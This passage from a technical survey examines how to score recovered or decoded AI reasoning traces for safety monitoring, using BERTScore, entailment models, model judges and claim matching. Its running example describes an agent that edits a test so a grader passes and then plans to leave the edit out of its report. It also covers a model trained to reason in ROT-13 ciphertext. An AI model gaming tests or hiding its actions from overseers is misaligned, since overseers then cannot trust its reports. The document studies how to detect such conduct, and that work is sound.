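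Results on real tweets were more mixed. For English tweets translated into other languages and back, average BERTScores fell as sentiment errors increased, but individual scores could still be badly wrong. "What is this amount of anger, I don't get it!" scored 0.89 against a reference about happiness, while a translation that had "My love is like clouds" where its reference had "Sweetie like clouds" scored 0.52, even though it preserved the sentiment.

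Earlier work had found that metrics can be less reliable around negation. Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *It's not a Non-Issue*, compared how BLEU and human raters ranked translation systems. For Chinese to English, the agreement between the rankings was 0.80 on sentences without negation and 0.47 on sentences with it, where 1 means identical order. On the same translations, agreement with human raters fell from 0.82 to 0.47 for METEOR and from 0.73 to 0.52 for another metric, chrF++. For some other language pairs, negation made little or no difference.

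The most systematic test from this period is *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022). Its 31,000 examples cover 35 kinds of change to English translations from ten languages. Each example pairs a reasonable machine translation with a copy that differs in one controlled way, such as a negation, a wrong name or a missing full stop. Karpinska and colleagues checked how often each of 14 metrics scored the altered copy lower. BLEU did so in 78.70% of cases and BERTScore in 98.11%. For the errors they classed as critical, the rates were 80.29% and 98.11%.

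These results are compatible with those of Saadany and Orăsan because the two studies tested different things. DEMETR's accuracy test checks only whether an error lowers the score relative to the unaltered translation. An overseer has one recovered trace and no error-free version to compare it with, so the size of the drop matters as well. Karpinska and colleagues also measured each drop as a fraction of the drop caused by an empty translation. For BERTScore, the fraction was 0.044 for a wrong number, 0.067 for a wrong gender pronoun, and 0.33 for putting the sentence in lower case, so a low score might mean a serious error or careless capitalization.

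In *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024) ran 20,000 Arabic tweets from a mental-health dataset through Google Translate. They then used a classifier to find tweets labeled as depressed or suicidal whose translations no longer seemed so. Manual checks confirmed about 2,200 mistranslations, around 800 of them critical. In one, a declaration of suicidal intent became a denial. The translations with critical errors averaged 0.91 on BERTScore, 0.59 on ROUGE-L and 0.30 on SacreBLEU, a standard implementation of BLEU.

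The 0.91 alone is not enough to condemn BERTScore. BERTScore values tend to fall near the top of the scale, and a version rescaled to correct for this averaged 0.51 on the same translations. Saadany and colleagues give no average for correct translations of similar tweets, so we can't tell from their study how well BERTScore would separate good translations from bad ones. Still, someone who reads 0.91 as "91% right" would be seriously misled. On the other metrics, scores were typically highest for critical errors that changed very little text, such as a deleted word or a misread negation.

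### Embeddings of whole texts

Newer systems often represent a whole sentence or passage as one vector and use the cosine similarity between two vectors as the score. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most such models failed a simple test in which a sentence's paraphrase should score higher than its negation.

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) ran a much larger version of this test on 29 embedding models. A program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part, and generates a new sentence from the altered graph. For example, swapping the roles in "The snake bites the tiger" gives "The tiger bites the snake". The embedding model should rate this as less similar to the original than a paraphrase such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". Two annotators checked 200 of the generated sentences and found that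 nearly all differed in meaning from the originals.

| Change | Altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Opposite word | 31% |
| Negation | 29% |
| Swapped roles | 21% |
| Deleted detail | 10% |
| More general word | 9% |

A failure rate of about one in five for swapped roles suggests that embeddings are unreliable for catching a wrong actor. The models varied widely, however, and sentence-t5-large did well on every kind of change. General benchmark rankings only moderately predicted which models would do well. The models tested were fairly small, so larger recent ones may do better.

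Frias's audit of a deployed "drift guard" suggests that a better model would solve only part of the problem. The guard raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between an instruction and its rewritten version falls below 0.60. It approved all 15 faithful rewrites, but it also approved all 56 edits that changed the meaning. Those 56 edits all scored at least 0.832, and changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608. The hardest changes for it to detect were weakened obligations ("must" to "should") and altered quantities, rather than negations.

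But embeddings do capture some meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine configurations ranked a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time. Older findings that embeddings rank reversals above paraphrases may therefore partly reflect test sets in which the reversals shared far more words with the original. However, the deployed model was near chance on a broader test of the ability to rank paraphrases above reversals.

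This helps a scorer only modestly, because real recovered traces don't come with matched wording. In Frias's tests, the best cutoff moved by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how much wording the two texts shared. Frias then tried to correct for word overlap. With its settings fixed on one collection of texts, the corrected check reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful rewrites) of 0.750 on a second collection but only 0.533 on a third, which came from a separate writing session; guessing gives 0.5. The collections were small, and one person labeled them. Still, the drop is a good reason not to trust a cutoff that worked on one decoder's output to work on another's.

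### Asking a model for one rating

A model judge can read both texts and write a single number as its rating. The scorer gives the judge a prompt that includes the two texts, a definition of "similar", and a scale, often with a description of what each range of scores means. The rating depends much less on exact wording than a count of shared words does, and a capable judge will notice a missing "not" in a single sentence. But noticing the error does not determine how many points the judge should take off for it.

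In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) measured this with seven judges, including three versions of GPT-5.6. They took passages of 1 to 19 sentences from Wikipedia and changed one sentence in each by adding a negation, replacing a name, place or date, or swapping "and" with "or". The judges rated how similar each altered passage was to its original, from 0 to 100.

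Every judge penalized negation most and swapping "and" and "or" least, a clear improvement on metrics that treat all words alike. For a single sentence and its negation, average ratings ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and the open model Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The penalty was smaller in longer passages. When one sentence was negated in a passage of 15 to 19 sentences, Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for 16%.

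Sol is not necessarily the worse reader, because the prompt asked about similarity and two passages that agree in 18 of 19 sentences are very similar. But if the one changed sentence is an agent's promise to hide something, a similarity score is the wrong basis for a safety verdict. The gap between the two models also means that, with a cutoff of 90, the same recoveries would make a method look nearly perfect with one judge and poor with the other.

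Other details of the setup move the rating too:

- **Position.** GPT-4o and Gemma 4 took off more points for changes in the first half of a passage, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points on average when the surrounding text was on the same topic. An intention stated at the end of a trace, like P6, could therefore get a milder penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no such bias.
- **Prompt.** Gemma 4's average rating for negated passages rose from 81 to 91 when Aksoy and colleagues removed the descriptions of the score ranges. It fell to 64 with a rubric that asked for equivalence and gave less credit for a shared topic.
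- **Surrounding text.** Scores were usually higher when the changed sentence sat among unrelated sentences. A related context gives the change something to contradict, which should help a little with reasoning traces.

To make the judgment more objective, one alternative prompt had Gemma 4 extract subject–relation–object statements from each passage, and a program calculated how many matched exactly. Even identical passages averaged only 58 out of 100, because Gemma extracted different statements from the same text on different passes. A scorer should first check what score a rating method gives two identical texts.

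The experiment does not test swapped roles or missing sentences, which are errors that matter for recovered traces. Its negation test always adds a "not", so it cannot show whether judges understand the new sentence or just react to the word.

### Fang and Marks's decoded reasoning

Fang and Marks used a single rating to score decoded reasoning, and their examples show what such a rating can miss. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, on about 85,500 responses with reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The model learned to reason in the cipher and answer in ordinary English.

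The test consisted of 50 questions that required two intermediate steps. One asked for the capital of the state in which the first American woman in space was born, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California before answering Sacramento. Its final answer was correct for 72% of the questions. Fang and Marks also translated its reasoning back into English and checked whether the translations named the right person and state, allowing for small spelling errors. The translations named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%.

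The decoding method did not use the cipher. It worked from the model's activations in four steps:

1. The *logit lens* applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer, which shows the token the model would favor if its computation stopped there. In the middle-to-late layers, this was often the English word behind the cipher text.
2. A program collected the most likely token at each position and dropped repeated words.
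3. A small model, Llama-8B, received the result as a "corrupted" transcript and rewrote it as a readable paragraph.
4. A larger model, Llama-70B, compared the paragraph with the plain text of the original reasoning.

Fang and Marks asked the larger model "how similar are these two texts?" on a scale from 0 to 10. A 0 meant that each sentence was about a different subject, and a 10 meant that each sentence had exactly the same meaning apart from minor differences in wording. For comparison, they also had the model rate reasoning transcripts from two randomly chosen questions against each other, and the raw cipher text against its plain version.

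Decodings from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40, which agrees with a separate word-by-word check of the logit lens. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 did little to improve the scores further. The best method used layer 58 but kept only tokens the model strongly favored. Fang and Marks conclude that unsupervised decoding can be "surprisingly effective" at recovering the full reasoning process.

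The ranking of the methods is convincing. The similarity scores are weaker evidence that the decodings got the important facts right, because Fang and Marks checked the person and state only in the model's own reasoning. They could easily have run the same check on the decodings, and two of their published examples show why it was needed.

In the first example, the question was about the US secretary of state in 2009. The model's reasoning names Hillary Clinton, who served under Barack Obama. The decoding identifies the secretary that year as Condoleezza Rice, under George W. Bush, and later as Clinton. The logit lens had produced the fragment "Cond" several times, next to parts of Clinton's name, and Llama-8B apparently expanded it into Rice's name. The fragment might reflect something real in the activations, since the model could have considered Rice before settling on Clinton. But as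 a recovery of the written reasoning, the decoding names the wrong actor and contradicts itself.

In the second example, the model reasons that Sally Ride came from California, whose capital is Sacramento. The decoding adds that Ride was born in Sacramento and that her year of birth was 1951. Neither claim appears in the reasoning, though the year is correct. The decodings in both examples stay on topic, follow the original's main steps and reach its final answer, so a judge could reasonably call them similar to the original reasoning. If the safety question depended on *who* did something, the first decoding would still be a poor basis for a verdict.

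### Where a single number is enough

Overall similarity works well for decisions like Fang and Marks's choice between layers. A developer may have dozens of decoder settings to compare on hundreds of traces, and checking every proposition each time would be wasteful. If the traces, judge and prompt stay the same, much of the judge's leniency affects all settings alike, so a large difference in the average score probably reflects a real difference in quality. BLEU was built for such comparisons. Small differences are less reliable, since a setting could gain a point by copying more of the original wording while dropping every "not".

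Similarity scores also detect total failure. The nonsense reviews in Saadany and Orăsan's study scored far below the others, and in DEMETR nearly all metrics that used a reference scored an empty, unrelated or scrambled translation below the original translation at least 99% of the time. If a decoder produces gibberish or describes the wrong trace, even a crude score will usually reveal it with almost no effort. But a low score is only a reason to check the output, because a correct summary in different words can also score low.

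A published score should come with the metric or judge, the exact prompt, and the length of the traces. BERTScore results should also name the underlying language model, since Zhang, Kishore and colleagues found no configuration that was clearly best everywhere. To help readers interpret the scale, include the average score for a reference compared with itself and the average for references paired with unrelated traces on the same kind of task. The second average shows how well a decoder could score just by producing text that sounds like an agent doing that kind of task, such as fixing a payment test.

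## Scoring by entailment

A similarity score measures how alike two texts are, but a safety verdict depends on what a reader can conclude from them. Entailment comes closer to measuring that. An *entailment model* takes two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and estimates whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, a task called *natural language inference* (NLI). It outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, one each for entailment, contradiction and neither ("neutral").

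When the premise is P6 ("I will not mention the edit in my report"), a good model labels "My report leaves the edit out" as entailment, "I will mention the edit in my report" as contradiction, and "My report will be short" as neither.

### From sentence pairs to a document score

Most entailment models learned from pairs of single sentences, whereas a reasoning trace may contain hundreds. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used a simple formula to bridge the gap:

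score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*(*dᵢ*, *sⱼ*)

Here *E*(*dᵢ*, *sⱼ*) is the probability that sentence *i* of the source document entails sentence *j* of a summary with *n* sentences. The formula takes the maximum over the source because one source sentence is enough to support a summary sentence. It averages over the summary because every summary sentence needs support.

Falke and colleagues used the score to choose among several machine-written summaries of the same news article. In a development sample, the share of articles whose top-ranked summary contained an error fell from 42% to 28% with the best entailment model. On new articles, where they had only a weaker model, the share rose from 26% to 29%. They also tried an easier test, choosing between one correct and one incorrect sentence about the same content. Five entailment models scored the incorrect sentence higher in 32% to 43% of cases,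 and people chose it in 16%.

Others had tried giving the entailment model the whole document at once, with results barely better than guessing. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) shows why this can fail. In one example, the source does not support the last of three summary sentences, yet an entailment model given the full document and full summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91. Comparing each summary sentence with every document sentence and keeping the best match gave scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67.

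The simpler of their two methods uses Falke and colleagues' formula with a better entailment model. The other uses the whole spread of probabilities for each summary sentence, because the single best match may be a fluke. It learned how to weight those probabilities from 10,000 examples. On six datasets of news summaries, it reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simpler method and 69.4% for the best earlier one.

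AlignScore followed in 2023. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how it cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, scores each summary sentence against each chunk, and averages the sentences' best scores. A chunk gives the model several source sentences at once, but standard training data rarely required it to combine them.

*MiniCheck* (2024) addressed this with artificial training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported the fact only when combined, and then a document containing both. A second document left out one of the two sentences, so it read much the same but no longer supported the claim. The resulting model has 770 million parameters and gives only two labels, supported and unsupported. On a benchmark of ten datasets, its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, 70.4%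 for AlignScore and 67.9% for the simpler SummaC method. Running it cost less than 1/400 as much as running GPT-4.

By late 2025, summaries were again being checked against whole documents. *PrefixNLI* (2025) compares each summary sentence with the entire source, using a larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which it calls the state of the art. Laban and colleagues' results had suggested that better training would make this possible. Splitting both texts into sentences raised one entailment model's balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%, but a model with more varied training data scored 72.1% with or without splitting.

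These methods still average over the summary, which dilutes errors much as a similarity score does. One false sentence in six lowers a perfect score to 0.83, and one in sixty lowers it only to 0.98. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve metrics on eleven datasets, suggests taking the minimum instead. The whole recovery then scores low if any sentence is false, but also if the entailment model wrongly gives a true sentence a low score.

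### What each direction misses

Every method so far uses the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Applied to a recovered trace, this *support check* tests whether the source supports the recovery's claims, as claim precision does. It detects inventions and reversals but not omissions, because a text that entails six statements also entails any five of them. In Laban and colleagues' example, deleting the unsupported third sentence raises the score from 0.67 to 0.985. A recovery that states only P1, the user's request, would score 1.

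The *coverage check* swaps the texts, as claim recall does. The table shows how an error-free model would label each of the five recoveries as a whole.

| Recovered trace | Support check | Coverage check | Correct verdict preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actor | Neither | Neither | No |
| Flipped intent | Contradiction | Contradiction | No |
| Missing step | Entailment | Neither | No |
| Harmless omission | Entailment | Neither | Yes |
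| Correct paraphrase | Entailment | Entailment | Yes |

The summary with the missing step passes the support check. The coverage check catches it but also rejects the summary with the harmless omission, because it penalizes all compression. The size of the penalty has little to do with safety. A summary that contains only P4 and P6 leads to the correct verdict even though it covers just two of the six propositions (0.33), while the one with the missing step has a coverage of 0.83 and leads to the wrong verdict.

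If entailment were required in both directions, the two texts would need to have the same meaning, and no real summary could pass. It is more useful to run the support check on the whole recovery and the coverage check only on the decisive propositions. In the running example, the coverage check would then reject the wrong actor, the flipped intent and the missing step, and pass the other two. The support check is still needed because invented claims do not lower coverage.

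In practice, too, a score for one direction is a poor guide to the other. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) treats coverage of key points as recall and faithfulness as precision, and reports that metrics for one do not capture the other. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* reports on a method that extracts important sentences and then rewrites them. A model judge gave its summaries 4.99 out of 5 for faithfulness, while human raters gave them 2.77 for completeness. Its summary of a guide to cutting vegetables into thin sticks left out the final cutting step.

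The published accuracy figures for SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck all come from support checks. They may not carry over to coverage checks, where the premise is a short summary and the hypotheses are sentences from a long trace. Such sentences often make little sense alone ("Actually, I will mention it"). *MiniCheck* tested whether fact-checkers do better when GPT-4 first rewrites the claims to stand on their own. GPT-4 changed 11% to 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but no fact-checker became more accurate on average. The rewriting may matter more for reasoning traces, where a sentence can refer to something much further back.

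### Wrong actors and the label "neither"

The table labels the wrong-actor case "neither" because the user and the agent could both have decided to edit the test. Most readers would still call this a contradiction, and an entailment model might classify it as one too, since the people who label its training data often use the looser, everyday sense of the word.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) met the same ambiguity and used only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between "contradiction" and "neither" was so unclear in its examples. "The judge helped the actor" doesn't strictly contradict "the actor helped the judge", since both may be true, but a sentence that mentions only the judge's help suggests that the actor gave none.

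Counting only contradictions as errors is a bad choice for safety verdicts, although it avoids penalizing a summary for adding harmless background. Of the three verdict-changing errors in the table, it reliably catches only the flipped intent. The wrong actor passes whenever the model applies the strict definition, and the missing step passes in both directions because an omission contradicts nothing. Many invented claims also pass.

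On Laban and colleagues' news summaries, their trained method did only slightly worse using contradiction probabilities alone (72.5%) than using entailment probabilities alone (74.4%). That result covers only support checks, so it doesn't show how many omissions a contradiction count would miss. A scorer should treat anything other than entailment as a failure. The three labels still help diagnose failures, because in a coverage check a contradiction points to a reversal and "neither" usually points to an omission.

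### Shared words mistaken for entailment

Entailment models can also rely on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues built 30,000 simple sentence pairs to test whether models treat a sentence as entailing any other sentence made from its words. A BERT model that did well on a standard benchmark got every subject–object swap wrong. For example, it treated "The judge called the lawyer" as entailing "The lawyer called the judge".

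The training data encouraged this. The standard collection contained 2,158 pairs in which the premise entailed a hypothesis made only from the premise's words, and 261 in which it did not. About half of those 261 had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could therefore learn that a missing "not" means contradiction. This shortcut gives the right label for the flipped intent in the running example, but it could also lead the model to reject the correct paraphrase "My summary leaves the change out", which has no "not" either.

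The same BERT model also mishandled conditions. It always accepted inferences like the one from "If the resident doctor left, the lawyer danced" to "The lawyer danced" (adapted from one of McCoy and colleagues' sentence types). A scorer that made this mistake would treat "I will not mention the edit if the user has already approved it" as support for the recovery "I will not mention the edit", and the overseer would get a false alarm. Summarizers do make such errors. In one of Falke and colleagues' examples, a news story discussed what would happen if a judge approved new police training materials, and the summary described them as already approved. In another, the summary stated that Prince George, rather than the duchess, was about to give birth.

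A wrong actor is especially easy to miss when the premise is a whole trace. For example, every word of "The user decided to edit the test instead" appears in the reference, because P1 mentions the user and P4 contains the rest.

Two entailment models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in how often they recognize that swapping a sentence's subject and object changes its meaning. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), retrained copies of one model got between 0% and 66% of these swaps right, with an average of 19%. A scorer therefore has to test the exact copy in use, for example with planted errors, rather than rely on results for another copy.

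Larger entailment models do much better. *TRUE* reports results as AUC, the chance that a supported text scores higher than an unsupported one, where 50 means guessing and 100 is perfect. One of its datasets pairs sentences that use nearly the same words but often differ in meaning, for example because a record's producer and drummer are swapped. On this dataset, word overlap scored 51.1, BERTScore 77.5, and an 11-billion-parameter entailment model 86.4. The SummaC method, with a smaller model but well-chosen training data, reached 88.2. Across nine datasets, the large entailment model averaged 81.5, ten points above BERTScore, and a smaller version averaged 76.8. Swapped roles are no longer a basic obstacle, though a model scoring 86.4 still ranks many unsupported texts above supported ones.

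### Long traces and scattered evidence

Long sources remain a problem. In *TRUE*, the three best metrics all became less accurate when the source was longer than 200 tokens. The large entailment model still had an AUC above 82.5 in the longest group, sources of more than 500 tokens, but many reasoning traces run to thousands. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) tested six metrics on longer texts with seven kinds of edits that don't change the facts. Most metrics did better when they could draw on more of the source, though this varied by subject area. The paper recommends developing metrics that can reason over several passages.

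Some statements follow only from several sentences together. In an earlier example, an agent writes "Section 3 of the report covers the test edit" and, much later, "I will leave out section 3". The recovery "The agent will leave the test edit out of its report" is correct, but neither sentence entails it alone. A method that compares sentence pairs would mark it as unsupported. AlignScore's chunking helps only if both sentences fall into the same chunk. MiniCheck's training targets such combinations, but its artificial documents average under 200 words, and its benchmark does not require the model to connect widely separated evidence.

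Taking the best match can also produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent writes P6 and later adds, "Actually, I will mention it." A recovery that contains only the original intention gets full support from P6, because the maximum doesn't account for the sentence that withdraws it. This causes a false alarm. If the agent instead promises to report the edit and later decides to hide it, a recovery that contains only the promise also gets full support, which causes a false clear. Reading the whole trace at once can prevent both errors if the model keeps track of which statement came last.

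### Entailment models or model judges

A model judge can assign the same labels without special training. *MiniCheck* found little difference in accuracy between a small trained model and GPT-4, but later studies have reached different conclusions about which approach works better.

The strongest case against model judges comes from *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), which examined short advertising "highlights" that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. For 120 of them, the study compared automatic scores with the share of human annotators who saw an error. Excluding annotators who failed an attention check left about 20 judgments per highlight.

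| Score | Strength of correlation with human error judgments |
|---|---|
| Entailment probability, newer model | 0.67 |
| Share of words found in the description | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| Contradiction probability, newer model | 0.36 |
| Entailment probability, older model | 0.08 |

The difference between the two entailment models matters at least as much as the success of the better one, because a scorer who had tried only the older model would have given up on the method. Simple word overlap probably did well because of the kind of error involved. A highlight that invents a view of the Hudson River uses words that the hotel's description lacks, whereas reversing an intention in a reasoning trace adds no new words. Contradiction probabilities did much worse than entailment probabilities, which fits the same explanation, because an invented view need not contradict anything.

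Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that model judges are unreliable for this task. But they tested the judges on different data and required them to mark the exact words containing an error, which is harder. GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few. Gemma 3 came closest to the human distribution of error types.

The human labels for this second task were poor. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, and when the company's experts reviewed a sample, slightly over half of the marked passages contained no error. On these data, the newer entailment model's correlation with human judgments also fell, from 0.67 to 0.22. The study's figures show that on longer descriptions, no judge agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. The study reports this as a general result, but on shorter descriptions GPT-4o's agreement with two groups of annotators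 was 0.15 and 0.10, while the groups' agreement with each other was 0.11 (F1 for the marked passages and error types). The study therefore gives good evidence for the newer entailment model but no fair comparison between it and the judges.

*Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) was more favorable to model judges. It compared several kinds of metrics on question answering and dialogue summaries, and found that judges were the most consistent across tasks. For summaries, scores from a judge that rated each point separately on a five-point scale had a correlation of 0.47 with human ratings. When a judge rated the whole summary at once, the correlation was only 0.16, below BERTScore's 0.22. The best method asked for a yes-or-no answer on each point and adjusted it by the judge's confidence, which raised the correlation to 0.58.

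Malin and colleagues did not test an entailment model, so their results do not contradict the 0.67 from the hotel study. Their setup also favored the judges, because the judges compared each point with a short human-written summary instead of searching a long description for errors, and the human raters had also scored the summaries point by point. The gap between 0.47 and 0.16 suggests that the amount of text a judge assesses at once may matter as much as the choice between a judge and an entailment model.

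The hotel result also does not carry over to every subject. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, average entailment correlated at only 0.30 with human faithfulness scores on 51 pairs of texts. Contradiction scores did worse, and the metrics were least reliable for plausible claims that the source did not support.

None of these comparisons includes the strongest current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4o or the small Llama model that Malin and colleagues used. But a model that reads better is not necessarily a stricter judge. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, the model judge gave all five summarization methods between 4.96 and 4.99 for faithfulness, while human ratings ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. A judge this lenient accepts invented claims in a support check, and in a coverage check it can mark a decisive proposition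 as conveyed when the recovery has lost it.

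## Matching claim by claim

Malin and colleagues' results suggest that a judge does better when it assesses less text at once. *Claim-level matching* goes further by splitting both texts into single statements and checking each one against the other text. The scorer can then identify which statements were lost or altered.

### The procedure

1. Split the reference trace and the recovered trace into claims, using the same instructions for both.
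2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it alone. P6 in the running example, "I will not mention the edit in my report", becomes "The agent will not mention its edit to the test in its report".
3. Pair each reference claim with the recovered claim about the same event or fact, if there is one. A changed detail should not prevent a match, so "The user decided to edit the test instead" still belongs with P4.
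4. Label the claims. A reference claim is *conveyed* if the recovered trace entails it, *altered* if its partner differs in meaning, and *missing* if it has no partner. A recovered claim is *added* if it has no partner and the reference does not support it.
5. Count the labels.

If every claim has at most one partner, and *C*, *A*, *M* and *D* are the numbers of conveyed, altered, missing and added claims, then

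claim precision = *C* / (*C* + *A* + *D*)

claim recall = *C* / (*C* + *A* + *M*)

An altered claim lowers both measures. If a recovery merges two reference claims into one sentence, the claim counts for the two texts no longer match, so the scorer has to count supported claims separately for each text.

A claim's partner helps the scorer find the relevant passage, but the scorer should judge support against the whole of the other text. In the earlier example about section 3 of the report, the concealment follows from two sentences that are far apart, and neither is enough to support it alone.

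The table applies the procedure to the running example. The last row is the earlier case where an otherwise complete recovery contains a false reassurance, "In the end, the agent told the user about the edit".

| Recovered trace | Labels | Precision | Recall | Correct verdict preserved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actor | 5 conveyed, P4 altered | 5/6 | 5/6 | No |
| Flipped intent | 5 conveyed, P6 altered | 5/6 | 5/6 | No |
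| Missing step | 5 conveyed, P6 missing | 5/5 | 5/6 | No |
| Harmless omission | 5 conveyed, P2 missing | 5/5 | 5/6 | Yes |
| Correct paraphrase | 6 conveyed | 6/6 | 6/6 | Yes |
| False reassurance | 6 conveyed, 1 added | 6/7 | 6/6 | No |

The labels locate every error, but the totals do not rank the errors by importance. Four recoveries have the same recall of 5/6, although only three of them change the verdict. Giving decisive claims more weight is one way to fix the totals, but the weights are only as reliable as the labels, which depend on how the scorer splits the text into claims.

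### From content units to FActScore

People matched claims by hand long before language models could. In Nenkova and Passonneau's 2004 Pyramid method, annotators compared several human summaries of the same material and marked the *content units* they shared. Each unit's weight was the number of summaries that contained it, and annotators scored a new summary by adding the weights of the units it expressed. Later work on *atomic content units* split a single reference summary into elementary facts and measured claim recall by counting how many of them another summary contained.

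FActScore (2023) measures precision instead. As Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, a language model splits each sentence of a generated text into subclaims, and the score is the percentage of subclaims that a source such as Wikipedia supports. The original test material was biographies, which consist largely of names, dates and jobs.

A score based on precision alone rewards saying little, so some later systems estimate recall by setting a target number of facts that a good answer should contain. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) leaves recall out on the grounds that such targets are subjective. Recovered traces don't have this problem because the reference trace supplies the list of claims. For decoded latent steps with no written reference, a known solution to the task can sometimes supply the list.

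### When splitting changes the meaning

If an agent writes, "I will not edit the test without telling the user," a careless splitter might produce "The agent will not edit the test" and "The agent will not tell the user." The agent said neither, and the second makes a promise to disclose any edit look like a plan to conceal it. A splitter can just as easily drop a condition, turning "If the user has already approved the edit, I will not mention it" into "The user has approved the edit" and "The agent will not mention the edit."

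Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, collected errors of this sort by examining cases in which a fact-checker was right about a whole text but wrong after splitting it. They found four types:

- The split omits context, such as a key detail or a causal or contrasting link between statements.
- A claim is ambiguous, often because of a pronoun or a phrase like "this event".
- The splitter breaks simple facts into redundant fragments.
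- A claim changes the original meaning or adds something to it.

Different splitters make different errors. FActScore's splitter is designed to produce the smallest possible claims and tends to create redundant fragments. The splitter from VeriScore, a related system, extracts only verifiable claims and tends to lose context. In an example about a Russian fighter jet, it dropped the sentence about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

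VeriScore's splitter looks for verifiable facts, so on reasoning traces it could skip plans, doubts and intentions such as P6. *TriQua*'s splitter also extracts only objective facts. Anyone who uses such a tool on reasoning traces should change its instructions and worked examples so that it keeps "I will" and "I might" statements.

Splitting text into claims can introduce errors. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had split from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 needed surrounding text to make sense. That is a low error rate, but most of the answers were factual prose about people, science and geography, with few of the conditions and changes of mind common in reasoning traces. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature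 that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth. It also warns that a split can be logically correct and still lose what a reader would infer from the original wording.

A splitting error can hide a recovery error. Suppose the reference contains the conditional statement about an approved edit, and the recovery drops the condition. If the splitter also drops it from the reference, both lists contain "The agent will not mention the edit", so the claims match and the false alarm goes unnoticed. This is another reason to check each claim against the other text and not only against the other list.

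Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each subclaim against the sentence it came from and discarding it if the sentence does not support it. In their tests, this raised the FActScore in 80 of 84 cases, which suggests that the discarded claims were mostly the splitter's mistakes. Discarding is not enough for a reference trace, because removing the faulty "The agent will not mention the edit" would leave no claim for the conditional sentence. The scorer should split such a sentence again, and a model can help. When Hu and colleagues had a model review its splits for the four error types and revise them, balanced accuracy on one set of ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0% with FActScore's splitter, but by only one point with VeriScore's.

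Splitting statements too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that checkers tended to accept unsplit multi-part statements on partial evidence. For example, a checker might accept "The agent edited the test and told the user" when the reference supports only that the agent edited the test.

### Pronouns and missing context

Step 2 of the procedure, making each claim readable alone, can change the scores of the running example. P3 reads "The agent considered fixing the bug", which becomes "The agent considered fixing the rounding bug" when written out in full. A recovery that omits P2 never mentions rounding, so it no longer conveys all of P3. Recall for this harmless omission drops to 4/6, while recall for the missing step stays at 5/6. The harmless omission therefore scores lower, even though it preserves the verdict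 and the missing step hides the concealment.

The wrong-actor recovery is unstable in the same way. If "the edit" in P6 becomes "the user's edit to the test", changing one name alters two claims.

*Molecular Facts* (2024) examines how much context to add to a claim. The claim "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs "In the US". In 1.7% to 9.6% of cases, however, rewriting added more than the claim needed, which makes it harder to tell which part is wrong. Biographies contain dozens of facts, so even a low rate can affect several claims in one text. Reasoning traces are usually longer. A sensible rule is to add only what a reader needs to identify who acted and on what.

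Sometimes it is unclear from the text who acted. According to *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), existing methods either ignore such ambiguity or assume it can always be resolved. A model that has to resolve every "they" will guess when the referent is unclear, and the guess will look like any other claim. If a recovery says that "they" decided to edit the test, and the text has mentioned both the user and the agent, the scorer should keep both readings and count P4 as conveyed only if the recovery supports it under both.

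### How finely to split

Scores depend on how finely the reference is divided into claims, even when the split is correct and the recovered text stays the same. The recovery with the missing step has a recall of 5/6 when P5 and P6 each count as one claim. If a splitter divides P5 into three claims (the grader checks whether tests pass, it checks nothing else, and this was the agent's reason), the reference has eight claims and recall rises to 7/8, or 0.88. If the splitter instead leaves P5 whole and divides P6 into "The agent will write a report" and "The report will not mention the edit", recall falls to 5/7, or 0.71.

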